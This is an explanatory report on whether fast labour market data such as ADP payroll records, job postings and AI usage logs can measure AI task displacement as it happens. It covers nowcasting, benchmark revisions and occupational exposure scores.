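# Can fast labour market data show AI taking over work as it happens?

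## What is task displacement, and what would it mean to measure it in real time?

Task displacement occurs when artificial intelligence (AI) does tasks at work that people used to do, whether or not anyone loses a job. Economists studied the same process with earlier machines. Interest has grown since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images on request) began to spread through offices. Governments now want to know how much work has moved to AI and who is worse off as a result.

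Official labour statistics help only in part. They come out weeks or months after the events, and statisticians designed them to count jobs and people, so they give little detail on the tasks those people do. Researchers, companies and governments have therefore turned to fast data, meaning daily, weekly or monthly records that become available sooner than official statistics or in finer detail. Fast data include payroll records, online job advertisements, unemployment claims, web searches and usage records, which are logs or summaries of what people and firms ask AI systems to do. Whether these data can reveal displacement as it happens depends on what traces a displaced task leaves.

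### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work, such as helping a customer who has lost a password. A job is one position at one employer, made up of many tasks. An occupation is a category of jobs with similar tasks, such as customer service representative.

Economists usually model automation task by task. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which a firm compares the cost of using a worker or a machine for each task and picks the cheaper. One task cannot replace another. A car, for example, needs both its welds and its brakes. When AI improves or becomes cheaper, tasks therefore switch to it one at a time, and the firm still needs people for the rest.

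The effect on the number of jobs depends largely on demand. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the working hours that each unit of output requires, and nothing else about the work changes. Employment then holds steady only if output grows by *s*/(1 − *s*). If AI takes over a tenth of the hours, output must grow by 11 percent, which a business could plausibly achieve if lower costs let it cut prices. If AI takes over four tenths, output must grow by 67 percent. Workers may also move to other tasks, old or new. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the example of bank tellers, who shifted from handling cash to customer service. They also relay a warning about "so-so automation", in which the machine is only marginally better than the worker. The firm still cuts staff, but productivity rises too little to benefit anyone else much.

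Surveys of employers suggest that most firms so far have changed tasks without changing headcount. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, summarises answers to the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey. Among firms that use AI, 44 percent reported that it helps people do tasks (complementary use), and 10 percent reported that it does tasks in a person's place (automation use). Of the firms that automated tasks, 71 percent had automated only a "small number". More than 95 percent of firms reported no effect on their employment, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. These figures do not translate into a number of jobs, because they are managers' own judgements and count small and large firms equally. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes similar findings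 from Danish research that linked workers' use of AI to their employers. AI changed how Danish workers divided their time and tasks, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings.

### Hires, separations and jobs that never open

Where employment does fall, it can fall in more than one way. An accounting identity connects them:

change in employment = hires − separations

Separations include quits, layoffs and other departures such as retirements. *Using Monthly Employment Change to Verify Hires and Separations Data*, a form that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics sends to employers, gives the example of a firm that has 10 employees in December, hires five people, loses one and has 14 employees in January. In real reports, the change in employment may not equal hires minus separations, because the Bureau measures employment around the 12th of the month but counts hires and separations over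 the whole month, and because a worker on unpaid leave can drop off the payroll without having left the job.

Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) reports 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million separations nationwide in October 2026, a net gain of about 0.2 million jobs. The first estimate from the separate payroll survey was a gain of 165,000, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). The two figures do not confirm each other, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts hires and separations every month to keep them in line with the payroll survey, as its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* explains.

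More than five million people leave their jobs each month, so an employer that wants a smaller staff often needs only to wait. SIEPR reports that human resources executives told researchers AI's effects appear more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in dismissals. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, the labour economist Liya Palagashvili described the data on young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI as "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative models came out. Avoided hiring is hard to measure because the person the firm would have hired can't be identified, appears in no layoff count and may well be working somewhere else.

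### What a nowcast is

A nowcast is an estimate of the current value of a statistic whose official figure has not been published yet. The forecaster picks a target, such as this month's growth in payroll jobs (*y*), and finds fast data (*x*) that moved with it in the past. The forecaster uses earlier months, for which both are known, to estimate a relation such as *y* = *a* + *bx*, then puts in the current value of *x*. When the official figure is published a few weeks later, the forecaster can calculate the error. After enough months, the errors show how far to trust the method.

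Economists' forecasts ahead of each jobs report face the same test, even when they rest on judgement instead of an equation. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that economists had expected about 90,000 new jobs for November 2026, but the first official figure was a loss of 6,000. That figure is provisional (the same release cut 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures), but forecasters at least agree on what they are trying to predict.

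### What the official sources record

Of the six US sources that matter most here, the Census Bureau publishes the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, the Department of Labor's Employment and Training Administration publishes the unemployment insurance claims data, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the other four.

| Source | What it measures | Delay | Occupation? | Age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
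| Payroll survey (CES) | Jobs, hours and earnings at about 119,000 employers, by industry | About three weeks after the survey week | No | No |
| Household survey (CPS) | Work and unemployment among people in about 60,000 households | Same release as the payroll survey | Yes | Yes |
| Job openings survey (JOLTS) | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs at about 21,000 workplaces, by industry | About a month after the month ends | No | No |
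| Unemployment claims | Applications for unemployment insurance | Weekly | Not in the weekly totals | Varies by state |
| Full count (QCEW) | Nearly all payroll jobs, by industry and county | About five months after the quarter ends | No | No |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Employment, earnings, hires and separations, from employers' insurance records | About three quarters | No | Yes |

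The payroll survey counts jobs, so a person with two jobs appears twice, while the household survey counts that person once. Only the household survey quickly provides employment data by occupation and age, but its sample is small. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*, a monthly change in national employment must be about 600,000 to be statistically significant at the 90 percent confidence level in the household survey, compared with 136,000 in the payroll survey. Goldschlag considers the household survey unfit for studying a group as narrow as programmers aged 22 to 25, and notes that its interviewers don't ask about AI.

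The Quarterly Workforce Indicators draw on millions of records and count hires and departures separately for each age group. They do not include occupation because most states do not require employers to report it, though Washington state has begun to. The delay varies by data product. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a guide to the federal sources, puts the lag at four to six months for the linked wage records behind the indicators. No official source gives timely counts of hires by both occupation and age, which would show avoided hiring most clearly.

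Analysts often use industry data instead. When job openings rose in October 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that finance and professional services had led the increase, under a headline about "AI-vulnerable fields". But a bank's openings include posts for branch managers and security guards as well as analysts, and the job openings survey cannot separate them.

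### One customer service team

An invented case shows how these sources would fit together. A US company employs 100 customer service agents. Three leave in a typical month, and the company hires three replacements. On 1 January it hands all routine queries, 40 percent of the team's work, to an AI system. The number of queries stays flat, so the company now needs 60 agents. It dismisses nobody and stops replacing those who leave. The team shrinks to 60 in February of the following year, more than thirteen months after the AI system took over the tasks, and faster data would not shorten that delay.

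The change appears first in the AI provider's usage logs, which contain the queries from 1 January onward. Within days the company takes down its standing advertisement for agents, and job-posting databases, some of which update daily, lose one entry. By the end of January the company has hired nobody instead of its usual three people, and the firm that processes its payroll has 97 names on the list instead of 100.

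Official figures would reflect these changes at different times, if at all. The payroll survey for January comes out in early February, but it covers the pay period around the 12th, so it would catch perhaps one of the three departures. The missing hires would enter the job openings survey about a month later. Both surveys would pick up the changes only if the company is in their samples. The full count for January to March arrives around the end of August. Its monthly job figures also refer to the pay period around the 12th, so the March figure would show about seven fewer agents than at the start of the year. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators for the same months follow near the year's end. Unemployment claims would not reflect the departures, because workers who quit can seldom claim. If the company stopped waiting for agents to leave and in June dismissed the 25 it still didn't need,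 claims could rise within a week or two, five months after the displacement.

Several of these steps may never occur:

- If the company runs an AI model on its own computers, no outside provider holds usage records. Where records do exist, they show AI answering a query, but not whether a person used to answer it.
- A company that recruits through referrals has no advertisement to withdraw, and another may leave one up with no intention of hiring.
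- Hires and payroll stay level if the agents move to complaints or sales, or if faster service attracts enough new queries.
- Claims may stay flat even when people suffer. A graduate who would have joined the team, and who has not worked recently, does not qualify for benefits.
- If the agents work for a contractor, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them with the contractor, so the loss appears under another industry. If the contractor is abroad, it appears in no US figure.

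Job postings can also fall before any record of AI use exists. A manager who expects AI to handle the queries next year may freeze hiring now.

### The missing official series

Researchers can check a nowcast of jobs against the official figure once it is published, but they can't check a nowcast of AI displacement this way because no agency publishes a series of tasks or jobs that AI has displaced. Equitable Growth concluded in August 2026 that existing federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is driving changes in the labour market, and that no single source can reliably identify firms that shed jobs through attrition.

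Part of the gap is administrative, and Congress has begun to push for better data. A directive attached to the 2026 federal budget called on the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects, "including job loss, creation, and displacement", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). Roll Call reports that a Senate bill would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, although that would miss the customer service team above. Goldschlag proposes using the job openings survey to ask employers how many hires and separations AI caused. He expects the answers to be useful at first but to become less reliable, because a firm that has reorganised around AI can no longer tell whether staff changes came from the software or the reorganisation. The wording of survey questions also affects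 the results. When the Census Bureau began asking firms in November 2025 about AI in "any business function", instead of only in producing goods and services, the share reporting AI use jumped from 10 to 17 percent.

Even perfect questionnaires would not close the rest of the gap. AI's effect on employment is the difference between the number of jobs that exist and the number that would have existed without it, and nobody can count the second number. In the invented company it is 100, because the example fixed the volume of queries. In a real company, sales and interest rates would have changed during the same thirteen months, and the manager might have cut the team even without AI. Researchers can check a payroll or postings series against official counts of jobs and hires. But to attribute part of a decline to AI, they have to estimate how many jobs would have existed without it, using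 workers and firms that AI has affected less.

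## How accurate are fast jobs figures once the full count arrives?

Total employment is the easiest test for fast data, because the samples cover tens of millions of workers and the estimates can eventually be checked against the full count. Payroll records give an accurate number of jobs, with a typical error of around half a percent, but a much less accurate monthly change. Since 2025 the US economy has added so few jobs that the error in the monthly change is often larger than the change itself.

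### From payroll records to a national estimate

The best-known private series comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for more than 26 million US workers, about a fifth of the private workforce. The official payroll survey reaches a similar number. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics draws most of its sample at random from unemployment insurance records, while ADP has only the firms that chose to buy its services. Brynjolfsson, in *How representative is ADP employment data?*, reports that these clients are larger than the average employer and tend to grow faster. Manufacturers hold 9 percent of ADP's payroll accounts but make up only 3.5 percent of US workplaces. (Brynjolfsson helps to produce ADP's monthly report.)

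Economists at the Federal Reserve Board built their own index from ADP's records. Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*, a study that first appeared in 2019, describe the method:

1. They calculate growth only at employers that appear in the records two weeks running. Otherwise ADP would seem to create jobs whenever it won a customer.
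2. They sort employers into cells by industry and size, and weight each cell by its employment in the full count.
3. They average the weeks into months and remove the usual seasonal pattern, such as holiday hiring in shops.
4. Once a year they set the March level equal to the full count and spread the correction evenly over the preceding twelve months. This is the benchmark revision.

The weighting step amounts to

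national growth = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + …

where *g* is the growth rate of ADP's clients in a cell and *s* is that cell's share of all jobs in the full count. Suppose factories employ 40 percent of the clients' workers but only 10 percent of workers nationally. In one month, employment falls by 0.2 percent at the factories and rises by 0.1 percent everywhere else. The raw records would show a fall of 0.02 percent, or 27,000 jobs in a private sector of 135 million. With the correct weights, employment rises by 0.07 percent, or about 95,000 jobs.

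ADP's own report follows similar steps, but also weights by state and corrects for the faster growth of ADP's clients. Neither method can correct for differences between businesses in the same cell. For example, a restaurant that uses ADP for payroll may be better managed than one next door that doesn't, but the weighting assumes they are alike.

### The record from 2008 to 2017

Cajner and colleagues compared their index and the payroll survey with the full count for each March, using both series as they stood before the benchmark revision. A negative number in the table means the estimate was too high.

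| March of | ADP-based index (thousands of jobs) | Payroll survey (thousands of jobs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −173 | −137 |
| 2009 | −451 | −933 |
| 2010 | 12 | −391 |
| 2011 | 709 | 229 |
| 2012 | 283 | 481 |
| 2013 | −230 | 340 |
| 2014 | −1,030 | 105 |
| 2015 | −853 | −259 |
| 2016 | −322 | −151 |
| 2017 | −623 | 136 |

The ADP-based index was closer to the full count in 2009, 2010, 2012 and 2013, and the survey was closer in the other six years. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.49 percent of employment, or about 560,000 jobs, for the index and 0.36 percent, or about 400,000 jobs, for the survey.

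The index did best in the recession, when policymakers most needed it. By August 2008 the economy had lost about 1.4 million jobs, according to the final figures. At the time, the payroll survey showed a loss of about 750,000 and the index about 1 million. Much of the survey's error came from estimating jobs at new firms. The Bureau cannot survey a firm until it is at least a year old, so it adds a forecast of the jobs that new firms create, less those lost at firms that close. In 2009 that forecast still reflected the better years before the crash. Without it, the survey's error would have been 216,000 jobs instead of 933,000. The Bureau now updates the forecast every quarter.

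The Federal Reserve's index overestimated employment growth every year from 2013 to 2017, which fits Brynjolfsson's remark that ADP's clients grow faster than other firms. ADP's published report is a separate measure, so these results don't show how accurate it is. That report was a forecast of the official figure until 2022, when ADP and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab turned it into an independent measure.

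### Two noisy readings of one growth rate

Cajner and colleagues then stopped treating the official monthly figure as the truth. They assumed that both series are imperfect readings of a true change in private jobs that nobody observes. In its simplest version, their state-space model has three equations:

true change this month = constant + 0.96 × true change last month + shock

payroll survey = true change + survey error

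ADP-based index = true change + ADP error

The weight to give each reading depends on the size of the errors. If the errors are independent, the best weight on ADP is the variance of the survey error divided by the sum of the two variances. The estimated errors had standard deviations of about 63,000 jobs for the survey and 65,000 for ADP, which gives ADP a weight of 0.49.

If the survey shows a gain of 100,000 jobs and ADP shows a gain of 40,000, the combined estimate is 0.51 × 100,000 + 0.49 × 40,000, or about 71,000. Its standard error is about 45,000, well below that of either series alone.

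The full model also uses the months before and after, which lowers the standard error to about 34,000. Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2019) found in *Tracking the Labor Market with "Big Data"* that leaving out ADP widened the margin of error by only about 20 percent, so most of the improvement came from smoothing over time. Smoothing helps track gradual changes in employment but makes sudden changes harder to see.

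The model also predicts that, with independent errors of this size, the gap between the two series should have a standard deviation of about 90,000 jobs. Chinn's *Two Measures of Private NFP Compared* examined the official series and ADP's current report after the February 2026 benchmark revision and found a standard deviation of about 90,000, with an average gap near zero.

Errors of this size almost never turn a gain into a loss in either series when employment grows by 200,000 a month. But if it grows by 15,000 a month and the errors follow a bell curve, one series should show a gain while the other shows a loss in nearly half of all months.

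### The shutdown of autumn 2025

On 1 October 2025 the US federal government shut down for 43 days, and the Bureau stopped publishing jobs figures. Forecasters had only private sources. Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026) reviews three of them:

- ADP reported that private employers had cut 32,000 jobs in September.
- Revelio Labs, which estimates employment from more than 100 million online professional profiles, reported a gain of 60,000 for the same month.
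- Gusto, which runs payrolls for over 400,000 small businesses, reported that small firms had lost 5,900 jobs in October.

Revelio Labs' *RPLS US Jobs Report* (2025) used the company's own series and ADP's to estimate the missing official figure for September 2025. The company regressed the official monthly change in jobs on the two private ones for January 2023 to August 2025, then applied the result to the two private figures for September. It estimated a gain of 38,000 jobs, but the 80 percent range ran from a loss of 63,000 to a gain of 138,000, too wide to establish whether the economy was gaining or losing jobs.

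The Bureau later estimated that private employment rose by 1,000 in October, against ADP's estimate of 47,000, according to the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* (March 2026). An error of 46,000 is small by past standards. But the headline figure, total employment, fell by 173,000 that month, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *January 2026 Employment Update* (2026). The whole loss was therefore in government jobs, which ADP does not cover. Gusto's figure is harder to judge because the Bureau publishes no monthly estimates by size of employer.

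The official figures kept moving too. The Bureau first put November's gain at 64,000 jobs, then at 56,000 and then at 41,000.

### How close the private series come each month

*Monthly Job Reports* also compares three private series with official private employment from 2022 through 2025. The third, LinkUp, collects its data from employers' websites.

| | ADP | Revelio | LinkUp |
|---|---|---|---|
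| Correlation with the official monthly change | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Months with the correct sign | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Months within 50% of the official change | 65% | 46% | about 50% |
| Months within 25% | 46% | 23% | about 30% |
| Months within 10% | 17% | 4% | about 10% |

The high agreement in the row on signs is weak evidence that the fast figures are accurate. Pew Research Center's *How ADP employment data compares with official BLS jobs reports* (2025) shows that official private employment fell in only two of the 44 months from January 2022 to August 2025. Predicting a gain every month would have been right 95 percent of the time.

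Pew's headline result is that ADP's figures explain 98 percent of the variation in the official ones, but it compared the number of jobs, not the monthly change. Both job counts have mostly risen since 2010, so they would correlate closely even if their monthly changes had little in common. Revelio's regression, which compared changes and used two private series instead of one, explained 53 percent of the variation.

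ADP's figures have become less accurate as growth has slowed. In three of the last six months of 2025, ADP showed a loss when the Bureau showed a gain, which is about what the state-space model would predict. In August, for example, ADP showed a loss of 3,000 jobs and the Bureau a gain of 38,000. For January 2026, the Joint Economic Committee lists 172,000 new private jobs in the official figures and 22,000 in ADP's. For November 2026, the most recent month, *Private sector added 76,000 jobs in November, below expectations, ADP says* (Kazin, 2026) reports a private gain, while the Bureau's first estimate for all employers was a loss of 6,000.

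ADP's early figures are sometimes more accurate than the official ones. In the first half of 2025 the Bureau lowered its monthly estimates by about 488,000 jobs in total as late survey responses came in. Brynjolfsson points out that the Bureau's revised total was only 14,000 above ADP's, and that ADP revised its own figures by just 2,000. Averaging the two early figures would have been more accurate than using the Bureau's survey alone, though half a year is a short record.

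The two series can also differ without either being wrong, because they count different people. In April 2020 the Bureau reported a loss of 19.6 million private jobs and ADP a loss of 6.1 million. ADP's main series counts everyone on the payroll, including people on unpaid leave, while the Bureau's survey counts people who received pay. In the first weeks of the pandemic, millions of workers were probably still on a payroll but not being paid, so ADP counted them and the Bureau did not.

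### Small against the level, large against the change

Recent benchmark revisions have drawn political attention, and the one for March 2025 was the largest since 2009. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it would cut the March 2025 count by 911,000 jobs, in its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025). The final cut, reported in its *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), was 862,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent of employment. The Bureau had cut its March 2024 count by 598,000 jobs, or 0.4 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025).

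In *Measuring Payroll Employment*, Decker (2026) argues that the revisions made to the payroll survey once the full count arrives are small. Since 2004 they have averaged 0.3 percent of private employment and have never reached 1 percent, while annual revisions to GDP have averaged 0.7 percent. The payroll survey is very accurate as a measure of how many Americans have jobs.

Most users, though, want to know how fast the number of jobs is changing, and by that measure the same revisions are large. A cut of 862,000 jobs spread over twelve months lowers growth by about 72,000 jobs a month. According to the National Association of Home Builders (2026), the updated figures lowered job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. That is a drop of more than two thirds, from a revision of half a percent to the total number of jobs.

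Even a small revision now matters. In August 2026, the Bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimated that the March 2026 jobs count was 79,000, or 0.1 percent, too high. The final figure is due in February 2027. The correction left growth over the year at about 11,000 jobs a month, according to *美国非农就业初步下修7.9万人，远低于市场预期，劳动力市场降温幅度有限* (李, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, so it removed more than a third of the year's growth. The same report gives the median forecast of 20 economists as an upward revision of 183,000. One day before the release, Berger (2026), in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, also thought an increase more likely.

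Decker gives several reasons for concern about the survey itself. Its response rate fell from 61 percent in April 2015 to 42.6 percent in March 2025, according to *Monthly Job Reports*. The Bureau's forecast for new and closing firms accounted for more than 70 percent of the private job growth first published for the year to March 2025. That forecast was fairly accurate, and caused only 14 percent of the 2025 benchmark revision. The rest came mostly from the survey, either because firms that did not answer differed from those that did, or because firms reported different numbers to the survey and to the insurance system. Monthly revisions have also grown. From 2020 to 2025, the first and third estimates differed by an average of 0.065 percent of private employment, or roughly 85,000 jobs, more than twice the gap in the previous five years.

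The benchmark revision also leaves the monthly pattern largely unchanged. The Bureau spreads the correction evenly, so a month that looked weak because of sampling error still looks weak compared with the months around it. If employment growth slowed after firms adopted a new AI system, the full count could confirm the size of the slowdown over the year, but the corrected monthly series would not reliably show the month it began.

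Private series depend on the full count at least as much as official ones do. Intuit, a software company, publishes an index of employment at firms with fewer than ten workers. *Monthly Job Reports* added up the index's monthly changes from 2015 onward and compared the total with an official annual series. The two agreed until 2017, but by 2023 they were about 680,000 jobs apart, or 4.8 percent of employment at these firms.

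### From the total to one occupation and age group

A payroll series can match total employment and still miscount particular groups of workers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 workers are over 30 and the other 200 are younger. If a series overstates the older group by 1 percent and understates the younger group by 4 percent, it counts 8 too many older workers and 8 too few younger ones, so its total is right. An analyst who trusted the series because of its total would wrongly report that young workers had lost 4 percent of their jobs.

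When the survey was checked against the full count for March 2026, the preliminary correction to total employment was 0.1 percent, but the corrections by industry were much larger and partly cancelled out. The Bureau's estimate was 1 percent too high for retail and 2 percent too low for transport and warehousing. In the information sector, which includes software publishers and much of the media, the survey had missed 87,000 jobs, or 3 percent, so anyone who looked there for signs of AI displacement was using a count that was too low. The Bureau expects larger errors in detailed series, mainly because each has a smaller sample.

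The full count doesn't record workers' occupations or ages, so it can't be used to check fast figures for either. ADP can weight its clients by industry, state and size because the full count supplies those totals, but it has no such total for customer service agents under 25. If ADP's clients hire fewer young agents than other firms of the same size in the same industry, the weights will not correct for the difference and the next benchmark revision will not reveal it.

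The household survey records both occupation and age, but it is a weak substitute. When Cajner and colleagues used its employment figures in their model instead of the ADP-based index, the figures had a weight of 4 percent in the best combination, even for total private employment, which is not broken down by occupation or age.

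## Do exposure scores pick out the jobs that AI affects?

Even a perfect count of customer service agents under 25 would not show whether AI contributed to a fall in their numbers. Most studies therefore give each occupation an exposure score, which measures how much of its work AI could do or already does, and compare employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations over time.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, apply this method to ADP's payroll records. They sort occupations by score into fifths and follow each fifth from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. The kept-pace gap measures how far the exposed group stands below where it would be if it had grown like the other:

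1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19, or 19 percent

Attributing the gap to AI requires two assumptions. The first is that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, which is false if, for example, high interest rates hurt exposed occupations more. The second is that the score puts the right occupations in the exposed group.

### From task ratings to a score

The main score in that study comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that at the time listed 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering quality. They chose between three ratings:

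- **E0 (not exposed):** the model saves less than half the time, or the quality suffers.
- **E1 (directly exposed):** the model saves half the time on its own, through a chat window.
- **E2 (exposed with added software):** the model could save half the time, but only if someone builds more software around it.

An E1 task scores 1, an E2 task 0.5 and an E0 task 0. The occupation's score, β, is the weighted average, in which tasks that O\*NET labels "core" count twice as much as "supplemental" ones:

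β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

Here E1 and E2 stand for the weighted shares of tasks with each rating. An invented order clerk at an online shop has three tasks:

| Task | Type | Weight | Rating | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' emails | Core | 2 | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Change orders in the company's system | Core | 2 | E2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Inspect returned goods | Supplemental | 1 | E0 | 0 | 0 |

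The weights add up to 5, so β = 3/5 = 0.6. This does not mean that AI can do 60 percent of the clerk's work, because the formula ignores how long each task takes and the rubric counts a task as exposed whether AI would help the clerk or replace the clerk. The weight of 0.5 is a convention meant to allow for the investment that added software requires. A weight of 0 would give the clerk a score of 0.4, and a weight of 1 would give 0.8.

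Eloundou and colleagues collected one set of ratings from people and another from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The people were the researchers and contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models, not workers from the occupations concerned. Their ratings matched GPT-4's about 66 percent of the time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use GPT-4's ratings.

### Scores based on abilities and on machine learning

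Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, start from abilities instead of tasks. Their method, which they first published before ChatGPT, links 10 applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Survey respondents rated how closely each application relates to each ability. The sum of an ability's ten ratings is its exposure, *A*. An occupation's score is then the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by how prevalent (*L*) and how important (*I*) each one is in the occupation:

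score = Σ(*A* × *L* × *I*) / Σ(*L* × *I*)

Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries have the highest scores. After ChatGPT appeared, Felten and colleagues recalculated the score using only language modelling, one of the original ten applications. The new score correlated at 0.979 with the old one, but only four of the original top twenty occupations stayed in the top twenty, and telemarketers ranked first. The choice of version would probably make little difference to a study of the top two fifths of occupations, but it would change the results for a study of the few most exposed.

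Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock published another kind of score in 2018, before generative AI. According to Eloundou and colleagues, raters used a rubric to judge how suitable each work activity was for machine learning, in which software learns from data. Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations were generally more exposed to language models, contrary to what researchers had found for machine learning as a whole.

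### How far the scores agree

Scores designed for generative AI rank occupations in much the same order. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) builds an index for British jobs that correlates at 0.75 to 0.80 with earlier scores of this type. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and its scores correlate at about 0.92 with β. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) scores occupations by their exposure to AI agents, which carry out work in several steps. These scores have a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ability-based score and 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings.

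Older scores pick out different occupations. The British index has a correlation of only 0.21 with suitability for machine learning, and of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's well-known 2017 estimates of automation risk. Webb's 2020 score, which compares the text of AI patents with job descriptions, is unrelated to either Felten's or Eloundou's, with correlations of 0.03 and −0.03 according to *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*

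There is much less agreement on how exposed jobs are. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading AI models the same rubric and tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement fell as low as 57 percent. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the example of accountants, whom Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated as highly exposed and a Google model ranked much lower. Henseke and colleagues used nine models. Any two produced similar rankings, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending on the model.

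Estimates of how many jobs are exposed to AI are unreliable because they depend mostly on which model did the rating. Comparisons of more and less exposed occupations can still be valid despite this disagreement, since they use only the ranking.

### Occupations that change groups

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested how much exposure scores depend on the weight given to E2. They had seven AI models re-rate 18,796 O\*NET tasks, using a 2026 version of the rubric along with recent news and research about AI. They then combined the ratings to fit recorded use of Claude. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5.

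| Weight on E2 | 2023 ratings (millions of workers) | 2026 ratings (millions of workers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 (usual) | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 ratings, the number of exposed workers can be 5.5 million or 74.1 million, depending only on the weight given to E2. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle this weight, because it expresses how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet. The weight also affects the ranking, since the 2023 and 2026 rankings have a correlation of 0.92 at the usual weight but only 0.54 when the weight is zero.

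Even at the usual weight, some occupations' scores change a lot between the 2023 and 2026 ratings. Court reporters drop from 0.96 to 0.21, which is below the average for all occupations, and general pediatricians drop from 0.48 to 0.05. Paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. A fall in court reporting jobs would count as a sign of AI displacement in a study that used the 2023 ratings, but a study that used the 2026 ratings would probably put court reporters in the comparison group.

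Occupation codes cause further errors. Eloundou's scores use the 2018 edition of the official US codes, while ADP's records use the 2010 edition. If one old code covers two new occupations with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, a simple conversion gives everyone under the old code 0.6, even if most of them do the less exposed job. ADP's records also lack a job title for roughly 30 percent of the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since improved their conversion and filled in missing occupations from the same worker's other records. The overall pattern stayed the same, but estimates that adjust for events at each firm were more sensitive to the changes.

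### Ratings from 2023 and AI systems of 2026

The raters behind β had in mind the GPT-3.5 models that the public could use in early 2023, plus software they imagined being built around those models. Researchers still rely on these ratings, which *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) calls a central input to the debate about the future of work.

The rubric in *Who Counts as Exposed?* describes a 2026 system that can plan, browse the web and use office software. With this rubric, six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than the 2023 ratings did (13.5 percent). But they put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the class that needs added software or image recognition, down from 41 percent. Most of the tasks whose ratings changed, up or down, had been in this class. The 2023 ratings therefore understate what AI can do directly and may overstate what added software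 would make possible.

Redoing the ratings with a newer model does not reliably track progress in AI either. In Henseke and colleagues' tests, average exposure fell from 0.40 with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.29 with the much later Gemini 3.1 Pro. It rose from 0.35 to 0.46 across successive OpenAI models, then returned to 0.35.

The correlation of 0.92 suggests that the ranking has stayed more accurate than the amounts. But a fixed score gives an occupation the same value every month, which is a drawback for detecting displacement as it happens. If AI became able to do a bookkeeper's main tasks only in 2025, a 2023 score would not reflect that change. If the scores were updated often, the gap between exposed and other occupations could widen simply because some occupations had changed groups, so researchers would also have to report the results with the old groups.

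### Do the scores predict AI use or employment?

Exposure scores predict fairly well which workers use AI. In the British survey that Henseke and colleagues analysed, the share of workers using AI software rose from 31 to 47 percent in the most exposed fifth of jobs between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, while it stayed below 10 percent in the least exposed fifth. A randomly chosen AI user has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-user about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The relation looks weaker across US occupations. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combines several scores into one and finds that, across 333 occupations, its rank correlation with the share of workers who reported using AI is only 0.28.

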